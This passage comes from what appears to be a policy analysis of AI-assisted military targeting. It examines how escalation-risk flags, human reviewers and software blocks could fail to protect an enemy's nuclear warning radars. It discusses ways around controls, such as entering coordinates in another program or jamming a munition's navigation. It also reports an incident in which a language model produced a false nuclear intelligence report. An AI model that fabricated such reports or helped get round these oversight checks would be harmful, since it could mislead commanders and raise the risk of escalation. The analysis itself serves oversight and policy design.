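Staff would find this failure by comparing the two lists and looking for coordinates that have a different status in each. They would need to repeat the comparison whenever either list changed.

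### A cyber or jamming attack gets a different check

Suppose the President has forbidden bombing the coastal radar. Software looking for another way to get bombers past it proposes jamming, which would kill nobody and leave the radar intact. The Joint Chiefs allow commanders to consider nonlethal means against a target that they may not attack with lethal ones, so the proposal looks like a sensible use of the rules. But jamming would also deprive Chinese officers of the radar's warning of incoming missiles.

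The Joint Chiefs say that nonlethal attacks need the same kind of special consideration as lethal ones, because poor timing or misuse can have unintended consequences. But in 2015 they had a detailed joint method for estimating collateral damage from bombs and none for cyber attacks and other information-based means. They told regional commands to work with US Cyber Command on a repeatable method. A later edition of the instruction may have closed this gap, but it is classified.

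Planners usually give a precision bomb a carefully measured point of impact, but for a nonlethal attack they can use a reference point that may not correspond to any physical location. Software that compares coordinates could therefore fail to match the restricted radar with the computer network that carries its data. This is an inference, but staff could easily test it on an old plan.

Some cyber operations face a stricter check than a bomb would, because the STAR process covers those likely to provoke significant retaliation. This check may not help if planners judge the likely retaliation by the physical damage. For example, SIPRI's researchers say a sophisticated cyber attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons could lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

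Officers could check whether any jamming or cyber missions target places on the restricted list. If the cyber unit identifies its targets only by network address, officers cannot make this check, and that is itself a reason for concern.

### Every strike is permitted, but together they blind the enemy

Suppose China uses six large radars to watch for missiles from the east. American rules do not ban strikes on such radars as a class, and officers judge each proposed strike by its own file. All the details in this example are invented.

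| Day | Attack | Why officers approve it | Radars still reporting to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American bombs destroy a radar | Its record mentions only air defence | 5 |
| 3 | An ally destroys another radar | The ally's list does not restrict it | 4 |
| 5 | Missiles destroy a relay station that serves air-defence batteries | It looks like an ordinary communications site, but it also carries data from two of the radars | 2 |
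| 7 | American aircraft jam a radar for one night | The restriction on it forbids only bombs and missiles | 1 |

If the last radar gives a false alarm on the seventh night, Chinese officers have no other radar to check it against. They may still have satellites, but they also know that an attacker has been disabling their radars for a week.

The Joint Chiefs recognise the general problem that effects tend to compound. They write that several attacks can produce more than the sum of their separate results, and that the outcome becomes harder to estimate as this happens. They ask planners to consider distant consequences, "especially political-military effects".

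They do not clearly assign anyone to count those effects afterwards. The stage of the cycle that assesses a strike covers damage to parts of the target, the whole target and the system it belongs to, but not any further consequences. In the invented sequence, analysts could correctly assess the first attack as damage to air defence and the third as damage to communications, but neither assessment would show that China had lost half its warning radars.

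A senior targeting board could notice the pattern, because its job includes keeping a broad view of the campaign. But the Joint Chiefs' sample agenda for this board covers the past 24 hours and progress towards the commander's own objectives. On most days, that review would show the loss of one radar or none. This suggests that a real board would miss the trend, but that is an inference, and a good intelligence officer might raise it unprompted.

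The number of enemy warning sensors still working each day is an easily defined sign of danger. Staff would have to include losses from jamming, cut communications and allied attacks, and start the count before the war. Otherwise, the first sign might be China dispersing its mobile missiles.

### How many would get through?

The following example shows how small error rates add up, using illustrative inputs because no government has published the real figures. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations a day for 14 days, and 1 percent of them concern nuclear-sensitive targets. An automatic escalation-risk flag catches 95 percent of those, and human reviewers catch half of those it misses. Each nuclear-sensitive target then has a 2.5 percent chance (0.05 × 0.5) of getting past both.

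| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations in 14 days | 1,000 × 14 | 14,000 |
| Nuclear-sensitive nominations | 1% of 14,000 | 140 |
| Targets the flag catches | 95% of 140 | 133 |
| Targets the flag misses | 140 − 133 | 7 |
| Targets the reviewers also miss | Half of 7 | 3.5 |
| Chance that none gets through | 0.975 multiplied by itself 140 times | About 3% |
| Chance that at least one gets through | 100% − 3% | About 97% |

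At 100 nominations a day, there would be only 14 nuclear-sensitive targets. The expected number of misses would fall to 0.35, and the chance of at least one miss would be about 30 percent. The accuracy of the flag and that of the reviewers are each the same in both cases.

A miss here means that the nomination of a nuclear-sensitive target goes forward without a warning. Officers may still reject it, or aircraft may never reach the target. If forces attacked only one nomination in three, chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one unflagged nuclear-sensitive target would be about 69 percent.

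A flag that caught 99 percent of nuclear-sensitive targets would reduce the expected misses from 3.5 to 0.7, but the chance of missing at least one would still be about 50 percent. To bring that chance below 10 percent at 1,000 nominations a day, the flag and the reviewers together would have to miss fewer than one nuclear-sensitive target in 1,300.

The flag also raises false alarms. If it wrongly marks 5 percent of the 13,860 ordinary targets among the 14,000 nominations, it produces 693 of them. Adding the 133 sensitive targets it correctly flags makes 826 referrals, or 59 a day, and only 16 percent of those referrals are for sensitive targets.

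The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never dismiss a real referral, which is optimistic when five out of six referrals are false. If they wrongly cleared one in ten of the 133 real cases, about 13 more targets would get through, nearly four times the 3.5 that the flag fails to mark. Reviewers who lose patience with false alarms could therefore let through more targets than the flag misses.

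Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would cut the referrals to about 19 a day, and almost half would be real. But programmers usually do this by making the flag less sensitive, so it misses more real cases. The right setting depends on which error does more harm. Wrongly delaying an attack on an ordinary radar might lead to the loss of an aircraft, while failing to flag a nuclear warning radar might contribute to a nuclear war, so there is a good case for tolerating many false alarms.

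It would also be hard for reviewers to catch half of what the flag misses, as assumed here. The seven targets it misses are among 13,174 unflagged nominations, about one in every 1,900. Reviewers would have to examine roughly 940 of these nominations a day to find a nuclear-sensitive target every four days. If nobody reviewed the unflagged nominations, the expected number of misses would double to seven.

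### When one mistake affects a whole class

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but real errors often have a common cause. One wrong label on a class of targets can make the software miss all of them.

Suppose seven relay stations carry data from China's warning radars, and American analysts have coded all seven as ordinary telephone exchanges. A flag that caught every other nuclear-sensitive target would catch 133 of the 140, or 95 percent, the same overall rate as the flag in the first example. But it would miss every relay station, and if they were struck, China could lose the data from all its warning radars.

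Human reviewers would help less than before. If they relied on the same code, they would approve all seven stations instead of half. Before the Belgrade embassy strike, several offices likewise checked the target against data that contained the same mistake.

Shared errors can also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the 140 targets fall into 14 classes of ten, and each class has a 2.5 percent chance of carrying a wrong label that nobody catches. The expected number of misses is still 3.5. The chance of any miss falls from 97 percent to about 30 percent, because there are only 14 chances for an error. But each error lets ten related targets through at once, and those ten could be most of an enemy's warning network rather than a scattered mix such as a garage, a supply depot and an empty launcher.

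Testing the software could miss the problem too. If testers took the correct answers from the same database, the answer key would also list the relay stations as telephone exchanges, and the software would get full marks for leaving them unflagged. Testers would need answers from another source, such as intercepted signals showing which units use each station. They would also need separate results for radars, relay stations, launchers and command posts.

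SIPRI's researchers suggest training standards that would require operators to cross-check information from several sources and systems. Cross-checking only works if the sources are independent. Two programs that read the same database count as one check, even if their displays look different.

When many sites share the same labeling error, correcting it once protects them all. If an analyst discovered on the third day that one relay station carried warning data, staff could search for every site with the same code and similar antennas, and hold back attacks on them until someone had checked them. The first clue might be an intercepted message or a radar link that failed after the first strike. Someone would have to connect that clue to the label while the software was proposing another 1,000 targets a day.

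## Can political review keep up?

Political leaders can keep up with fast targeting if they decide most cases in advance and save individual review for a small number of fixed targets. They could not personally review every nuclear-sensitive target that software might refer to them in a large war, and they have rarely tried to work that way. Even under President Johnson, who is famous for picking bombing targets over lunch, the fixed targets the White House approved accounted for only about 1 percent of American sorties over North Vietnam in 1966.

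### Johnson's Tuesday lunches

Parks describes the long chain of reviews that a proposed target in North Vietnam went through before reaching Johnson. Air commanders in the region drew up a list, which Pacific Command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's civilian staff and the State Department then each reviewed. By the end, each target had a single sheet of paper with four headings: the military advantage of striking it, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the likely civilian casualties, and the danger to people from third countries.

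Johnson discussed the sheets at an informal Tuesday lunch with his secretaries of state and defense, his national security adviser and his press secretary. Each guest graded every target, someone averaged the grades, and Johnson chose the targets. He and his guests also set the number of aircraft, the date, the route, the weapons and whether pilots could go back for a second attack. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended only about three of these lunches a quarter.

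None of the four headings covered how the Chinese government would interpret the strike. Johnson's guests could raise China themselves, and the State Department checked the list against current peace efforts. But a form influences what people discuss in a short meeting, so a modern version for nuclear-sensitive targets would need a line about the enemy's warning and command systems.

Official notes show how detailed the discussions became. In the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Wheeler defends a plan for 500 strike sorties against truck convoys, while McNamara argues for 200. In its *Notes of a Meeting*, Johnson and McNamara decide whether to resume bombing on a Monday or a Tuesday night, and McNamara then turns to a single numbered target.

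In mid-March 1965 the campaign consisted of one mission a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. The White House approved targets in weekly packages at first and in monthly ones later. In 1966 it authorised 22 fixed targets, or one every 17 days on average. American aircraft flew about 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam that year, only about 1,000 of them against those targets. On most of the others, pilots searched for trucks and other traffic along supply routes, under general rules about where they could fly and what they could hit. Johnson therefore controlled most of the bombing through those rules rather than at the lunches.

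Approving targets one by one caused problems even at this pace. American forces detected surface-to-air missile sites in April 1965, about three months before Johnson allowed any attacks on them. Crews then needed photographs proving that a site was occupied, and the North Vietnamese kept moving their launchers. By the end of the year there were more than 60 sites around Hanoi and Haiphong. The weekly packages also made American flight paths easier to predict, which helped the North Vietnamese set up missile ambushes. If reviewers relied on photographs to approve strikes on DF-26 launchers, those launchers could also move before approval came.

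Reviewers could also misjudge a target by looking at it in isolation. Military planners wanted to bomb a tyre factory that made 11,000 tyres a year, because North Vietnam had about 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and few spare tyres. McNamara's staff pointed out that the factory made only 30 tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer. They compared it with American industry instead of asking what North Vietnam would do without it. Reviewers who made the same mistake could treat one of six Chinese warning radars as expendable.

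The Joint Chiefs often left out targets they expected the White House to reject, so the president saw a list already shaped to his preferences. Parks blames the civilian restrictions for much of the campaign's failure, while an official who feared Chinese intervention would weigh the delays differently. But both could accept that, on Parks's figures, a lunch meeting can review a few dozen targets a year.

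### Approving a phase or a plan

In the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, NATO governments dealt with the problem of speed by approving the campaign in phases, each of which needed the consent of all 19 members. The first phase concentrated on Yugoslav air defences, and within days the alliance moved to a second, which covered a wider range of military targets. American, British and French leaders also reviewed some sensitive targets individually, especially in Belgrade. Commanders could therefore attack for 78 days without asking every government to approve each strike on a depot or radar.

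Approving a phase did not let each ally see every target. The United States planned some missions, including those of its B-2 bombers, through separate national channels. A B-2 carried out the mistaken attack on the Chinese embassy.

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out a different method for approving strikes on suspected terrorists, and their capture, outside areas of active hostilities, which in practice meant places such as Yemen rather than Afghanistan. The agency that would carry out the operations wrote a plan stating the objectives, the legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long the authority would last. Lawyers reviewed the plan, then the deputy heads of the main departments, then the department heads and finally the president.

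The plan also had to require near certainty before each strike that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. If the agency wanted to attack people other than named senior terrorists, the plan had to describe the types of target that would qualify and how the agency would choose among them. The president could then approve a class of targets and leave the agency to apply the conditions. Any change to the plan had to go through the whole process again.

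Under the 2013 procedures, even when lawyers found a target lawful, officials had to decide separately whether the United States should attack it, considering wider regional and international interests. A dual-use warning radar raises the same policy question, which the published targeting manuals leave to whoever notices the radar's nuclear role.

The Trump administration replaced the 2013 rules (White House, 2017), and a later administration replaced the Trump rules with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, partly declassified in 2023. The memorandum let the president approve named individuals as targets until the next annual review, and approve exceptions in advance as part of a plan for a particular country. In an emergency, the head of an agency could ask the president's national security staff for a faster decision. Agencies had to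 notify the White House when they carried out an operation, send a preliminary report within 48 hours and send a full one within seven days.

Parts of this system would suit nuclear-sensitive targets, especially the written conditions, the emergency route and the immediate notice to the White House, but approval that lasts a year would not. A named terrorist probably stays about as dangerous over a year, but a warning radar becomes more important to the enemy each time another radar stops working. Approval to attack a radar should lapse when the number of working radars falls below a set level.

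Counterterrorism also involved far fewer targets. Every day, the software in the earlier example would refer almost as many targets to senior officials as American forces struck in Somalia in all of 2019.

### What each form of approval gives up

Leaders can approve individual targets, classes of targets or whole phases of a campaign, or they can delegate the decision to a commander in advance. The examples in this table are invented.

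| Form of approval | Example | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target | "Destroy this coastal radar tonight" | Leaders' judgement about current conditions | Speed, and often a view of the combined effect |
| A class | "Attack launchers seen firing, but not warhead stores" | A consistent policy that crews can apply in minutes | Attention to unusual cases, and protection for anything filed in the wrong class |
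| A phase | "Begin attacks on air defences along the coast" | Political control over when the war widens | Control over what commanders attack within the phase |
| Advance delegation | "The regional commander may approve strikes on warning radars if bombers are under attack" | Speed, even if communications with Washington fail | The chance to reconsider as the crisis changes |

Class approval would protect the coastal radar only if the radar's record showed its nuclear role. Phase approval has the same weakness, and a permissive phase could cover dozens of such radars.

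AI also changes what an approval means after leaders have given it. Suppose ministers approve a phase of attacks on coastal air defences when staff can prepare 20 targets a day. If new software raises that to 300, the same approval allows a much faster campaign. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, makes a related argument about the law of war. The law permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. As an illustration, he compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many.

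A phase approval for a war with a nuclear-armed state should therefore include a numerical limit as well as a category of target. For example, ministers could allow up to 30 attacks a day on coastal air defences, or allow attacks until the enemy had lost two warning radars. Commanders would reasonably object that a cap gives the enemy time to repair and disperse. When they reached it, they could ask to continue, and ministers would decide whether to let them.

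Individual approval does not guarantee real control either, because the commander or president can only choose among the options that reach them. A War on the Rocks article argues that when armed forces reward speed and apparent certainty, AI-enabled workflows narrow the options well before a commander knows that anyone has made a choice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* reaches a similar conclusion. Johnson had this problem without computers because the Joint Chiefs filtered his target list, but a general who left out a target in 1966 at least knew why, and someone could ask him.

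Delegating strike decisions in advance raises the hardest question about nuclear risk. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official at the National Security Council, said that a future president might approve "option 1A" for destroying China's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region would then find and attack the individual targets. He said that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. His example was a deliberate attack on nuclear forces, but a president could also give blanket approval for a conventional campaign against air defences without learning that some of the radars give warning of nuclear attack.

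Delegation is easiest to defend for missile launchers, which may fire within minutes. Leaders could give crews a rule covering launchers as a class, but decide on each strike against radars and warhead stores, which stay in one place.

### Fifty-nine referrals a day

In the earlier example, an automatic flag referred 59 of 1,000 daily nominations for review, and only nine or ten of the 59 were nuclear-sensitive. If a board of senior officials needed 30 minutes for each referral, it would need 29.5 hours to review one day's referrals. A single board working around the clock would decide 48 cases a day, leaving a backlog that grew by 11 a day and passed 150 after two weeks. If it worked a more realistic 12 hours a day, the backlog would reach 490 in the same period.

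The planners could reduce this work in several ways. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Cases needing a full review each day | Hours of review each day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One board reviews everything | 59 | 29.5 | The queue keeps growing |
| The flag wrongly marks 1 percent of ordinary targets instead of 5 percent | About 19 | About 9.5 | The flag probably misses more real cases |
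| Leaders have already ruled on classes covering 39 of the 59 | 20 | 10, plus about 2 to check that the other 39 belong in their classes | A wrong class lets a target through quickly |
| Three boards share the cases | 59 | 29.5, or about 10 per board | No board sees the whole campaign |
| A perfect flag with no false alarms | 10 | 5 | Nobody can build one |

One board could manage the second arrangement. But if the stricter setting reduced the share of nuclear-sensitive targets the flag catches from 95 percent to 90 percent, the flag would miss 14 of them in two weeks instead of seven.

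Class approval would shorten the queue without changing the flag. Before the war, leaders could decide that American forces would not attack warhead stores, could attack launchers seen firing, and would need permission to attack radars with a missile-warning role. Staff would then spend about three minutes checking the label on each of the 39 covered cases. It would be a mistake to cut this check, because it would be the only chance to catch a mislabelled relay station.

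Parallel boards keep the full 30 minutes, but no board sees every proposed strike. If three proposed strikes on warning radars went to three boards at random, there would be only a one-in-nine chance that a single board saw all three. The boards should therefore divide the work by system. One would take every sensor and communications link that might serve nuclear warning, including those proposed for jamming or cyber attack, and the others would take missiles, airfields and stores. The sensor board might be busier than the others, but it would notice when the enemy was losing its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

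Even a perfect flag would refer ten real cases a day, which would take five hours at 30 minutes each. A president could not spend that long on them every day for two weeks and also manage the rest of the war. He could decide all ten in 50 minutes if staff reduced each one to a five-minute briefing, but he would then depend heavily on whoever wrote the briefings, as Johnson did.

Nominations would also exceed these averages at times, and a day with three times the normal number would need 88.5 hours of review. A 30-minute review would be too slow when a drone crew expects a launcher to fire in six minutes, even if no other case were waiting. Adding boards would not solve that problem, because the review itself causes the delay.

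Reviewers could also clear the queue by spending less time on each case. At 20 seconds each, one person could decide all 59 referrals in about 20 minutes. Whether political review can keep up therefore depends on how much checking reviewers do in the time they have, and how well they do it.

### How well people check machine advice

Researchers worry about automation bias, but people can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The best recent military experiments found more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

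Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After some practice, they judged ten aircraft, with part of each picture hidden and only seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment also varied whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

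They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The figures below come from the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
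| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful estimate of automation bias because it counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow a bad recommendation. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had a good testing record. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but their study design cannot prove it.

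The result is encouraging, but it is limited as evidence about reviewing nuclear-sensitive targets. The participants were cadets, not experienced targeting officers, and no lives depended on their answers. They could also see the evidence, whereas a picture of a telephone exchange doesn't show that it carries launch orders. The experiment tested only how people respond to advice, not whether they notice a problem when the machine gives no warning. Reviewers would have to do that for the seven nuclear-sensitive targets that the flag misses.

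Rejecting correct advice would also be dangerous here. A strike on a radar that serves nuclear forces can go ahead because a tired officer dismisses the software's warning as another false alarm (algorithm aversion), or because the officer trusts the software when it recommends the radar as an ordinary target (automation bias).

Israeli evidence points in a similar direction. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence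 officers, but that this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. He found no automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

The effect of the extra detail suggests that warnings should include their evidence. An officer is more likely to take a "nuclear-sensitive" label seriously if the screen also shows which intercepted signals link the site to a missile brigade. Because secrecy often keeps such intelligence from targeting staff, leaders would have to decide before a war how much to share.

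Neither military experiment shows what happens when reviewers work under pressure for weeks. A medical study gives some idea of the effect of time limits. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

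The AI improved the experts' results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert abandoned a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong one. The time limit did not make this more frequent, though under pressure the experts relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. Those with more professional experience relied on it less. Some other studies have found that time pressure increases reliance on machines, while others have found that it reduces it. A strike decision is a yes or no, so the finding of larger errors in estimating a percentage may not apply directly.

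Simulations published by the Australian Army Research Centre also found that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. A commander who has seen a warning may therefore not have considered it.

Reports from recent wars are harder to interpret. Journalists reported in 2024 that Israeli officers approved some of the people marked by Lavender after as little as 20 seconds, and Black Box Warfare repeats that figure. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting that the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders accepted. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) still lists Lavender among systems whose operators reportedly lacked time to check. If the 20-second figure is right, it applied only to some approvals, so it can't be taken as the average.

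The American figures mostly measure preparation. Before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100, according to earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite. About 20 people matched the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither that comparison nor the figures from the Iran campaign show how long commanders spent deciding.

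The evidence therefore does not support the common claim that people rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes, but it also does not show that a senior board would find a missing fact. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The board might therefore be less alert on the eleventh day if a flag had been right for the previous ten.

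### What the law requires

The main public American rules on AI and force do not require a political leader to review a conventional strike because its target has a nuclear role. The classified instructions for the STAR process may require this. The other rules cover either force in general or the use of nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an American government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no single standard for every case. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only ranks targets for an officer would seem to fall outside it, while an autonomous missile fired at a warning radar would be covered. The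 radar's nuclear role does not change the standard in either case.

The directive is likely to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security also described the update as pending, and noted that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy and doctrine restrict how forces use them.

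Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require appropriate human judgement, ways for people to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgement. That ban would cover targeting software, which the current directive mostly does not. But the draft does not define how much judgement is enough, so a quick approval might meet the requirement.

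The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The required records would be valuable even without a stricter standard, because investigators could use them to learn whether anyone had seen a warning before a strike.

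The Senate draft also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons. Her proposal seems to concern where American nuclear weapons would land, so adopting it would probably not have protected an enemy's nuclear forces from conventional attack.

Existing statutory language has the same focus. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The section also covers nuclear safeguards and the checking of orders. Congress titled it a "sense of Congress", which normally states a position without creating a duty courts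 can enforce.

An earlier American commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, went a little further. It promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" could include early warning, but only the warning an American president would rely on. The commitment would not stop American software from helping to destroy the radars that warn a Chinese leader.

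In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi each endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer calls this an agreement, but Vaddi, who worked on the issue in the White House, describes it as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting. Messmer suggests extending the commitment to all nuclear-armed states. That would include more governments but still cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Firing a conventional missile at a Chinese warning radar on a computer's recommendation would still not violate the commitment.

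## Could software enforce the restriction?

Software could enforce a restriction more reliably than people when the target is fixed, its nuclear role is on record and the strike passes through a system that the software controls. It would be much less reliable at identifying unrecorded nuclear roles. Language models are too inconsistent to rely on for declaring a strike safe, though they could flag concerns for a person to address.

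Suppose a restricted target list has 5,000 entries and staff propose 1,000 targets a day. Comparing every proposal with every entry takes five million distance calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in about a second. People have failed at far smaller versions of this task, including before the attack on the Kunduz hospital.

Faster targeting strengthens the argument. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites a report that Maven lets an operator sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds for each target, enough to read a warning but not to research what else a radar does.

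### How strong should the control be?

The weakest control is a warning that the user can dismiss. A default block is stronger because it holds the target nomination until a named authority, such as the Secretary of Defense, releases it. The strongest is a block built into the weapon or its mission plan, so that a missile cannot be aimed at a restricted site.

| Control | If nobody responds | If the link to headquarters fails | Main cost |
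|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The strike can go ahead | A locally stored warning still appears | Users may learn to dismiss it |
| Default block | The strike stops | The strike stays blocked, even if leaders would have allowed it | Delay and missed targets |
| Block in the weapon or mission plan | The weapon cannot attack the site | The block still works | Changing it may take hours, and the enemy may recover it from wreckage |

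The first two controls work differently when people are busy. Officials reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike. If those alerts had been default blocks, the school would have stayed off the strike plan until someone looked at it.

A default block works only if every strike has to pass through it. Planners can bypass it if they can read the coordinates to a pilot over the radio or enter them in another program. The best place for a block is probably the software that assigns aircraft and weapons, since planned strikes go through it whichever unit proposed them. But a crew that finds and attacks a target by itself may never use that software.

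A built-in block could cover such cases. A loitering munition could carry a map of places where it must not fly or dive, which might prevent accidents like the one General Chauhan described near the Kirana Hills. But the munition may crash on enemy soil, where the enemy could recover the map. Jamming could also give the munition a false position, causing it to enter a forbidden area undetected by its own navigation system. A block in a missile also would not stop a cyber unit from disabling the same radar.

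The controls could reasonably differ by target and weapon. Warhead stores and strategic warning radars do not move, so a default block that only the President can lift would cause little delay in most cases. Loitering munitions need a built-in block because they may choose a target when nobody is watching. If a missile launcher is about to fire, commanders may accept nothing stronger than a warning.

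### Five ways to compute the flag

An escalation-risk flag needs a rule for deciding which targets to mark. At least five are possible, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | Inputs | Likely errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List lookup | Coordinates and identification numbers of restricted targets | Misses anything unlisted, moved or wrongly located | Constant upkeep |
| Exclusion zone | Boundaries on a map | Protects ordinary forces inside and misses nuclear ones outside | Military targets left alone |
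| Classifier | Images, signals and text about the site | Confuses assets that look alike and repeats errors in its training labels | Expert labelling of rare examples |
| Link analysis | A map of cables, radio links and command relationships | Misses unknown links, or flags almost everything | Secret intelligence that few staff may see |
| Running count | Enemy sensors, their coverage and all damage to them | Relies on late or wrong damage reports | Reports from every ally and cyber unit |

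List lookup takes the least computing, but someone must decide how close a match has to be. If the software flags only proposals within 100 metres of a listed site, it will miss a site whose recorded position is off by 150 metres. Widening the distance to one kilometre would catch that site but cover 100 times the area, which in a city could include hundreds of ordinary buildings.

An exclusion zone can protect things that analysts have not found, such as an unlisted relay station or a launcher hidden under a bridge. But the area it closes to strikes grows quickly with its radius. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around the garages of one DF-26 brigade would cover about 31,000 square kilometres. Eight such circles that did not overlap would cover about 250,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the United Kingdom. Commanders would probably accept a two-kilometre circle around a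 warhead store but not exclusion zones this large.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate what something is. It could probably recognise a very large warning radar from its shape, but it could not tell from a photograph which DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission. Flagging every DF-26 launcher would catch all the nuclear ones, but if a third have that mission, two out of three flags would be for conventional launchers.

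A language model could help by reading the written parts of the target's file, where a radar's warning role may be easy to miss, but it could also introduce false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an operation that American forces planned in spring 2026 after a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned boarding, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026).

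The accounts rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, and it is unclear from them how much of the mistake was the model's and how much the analyst's. But the false nuclear label brought American forces closer to a Chinese ship. Officers may treat the word "nuclear" as a reason to attack, so an escalation-risk flag should come with an instruction, such as "hold and refer to the Secretary".

Link analysis identifies what would stop working if a site were destroyed, which suits the telephone exchange that serves air-defence batteries and one nuclear missile brigade. The difficulty is that most communications sites are connected, directly or through other sites. If each site links to five others and no links loop back, 5 sites lie within one step of a nuclear command post, 25 within two and 105 within three. A more useful test would be whether the brigade could still receive orders by another route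 with the exchange removed from the map. If it could not, the software would block the strike. The result could be badly wrong if analysts had missed a buried cable, though the error would lead to unnecessary restraint.

A running count would address strikes that are dangerous only in combination. It would treat the same radar differently on the first day and the seventh, which a fixed list cannot do unless someone keeps editing it. Counting working radars is crude, because two may watch the same direction. Tracking how many directions at least two sensors still cover would be better, since a second sensor lets an officer rule out a false alarm.

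The software must also subtract a radar from its count when someone approves a strike, without waiting for the bomb to land. Suppose China has five working radars and the rule blocks any strike that would leave fewer than four. If two American planning teams propose attacking different radars at the same time, and each check still counts five, both strikes pass and China is left with three. If a strike failed, the software would add the radar back.

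No public source describes an armed force using any of the five methods to flag nuclear escalation risk, though classified systems may do so. The closest documented practice is the US military's check of targets against its no-strike list. Nobody has published evidence that Maven checks for nuclear links. A running count of the enemy's warning coverage would be the newest of the five, and perhaps the easiest to build for a short list of large radars.

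Combining methods can help a great deal if they draw on different sources. If a list lookup catches 90 percent of nuclear-sensitive targets and a link analysis catches 80 percent of the rest, together they catch 98 percent.

### Secret lists, wider exceptions and false signals

The list of nuclear-sensitive targets is secret because it would reveal what the United States knows about another country's nuclear forces. More than 100,000 people now use Maven, so copying the list to every user's screen would be reckless.

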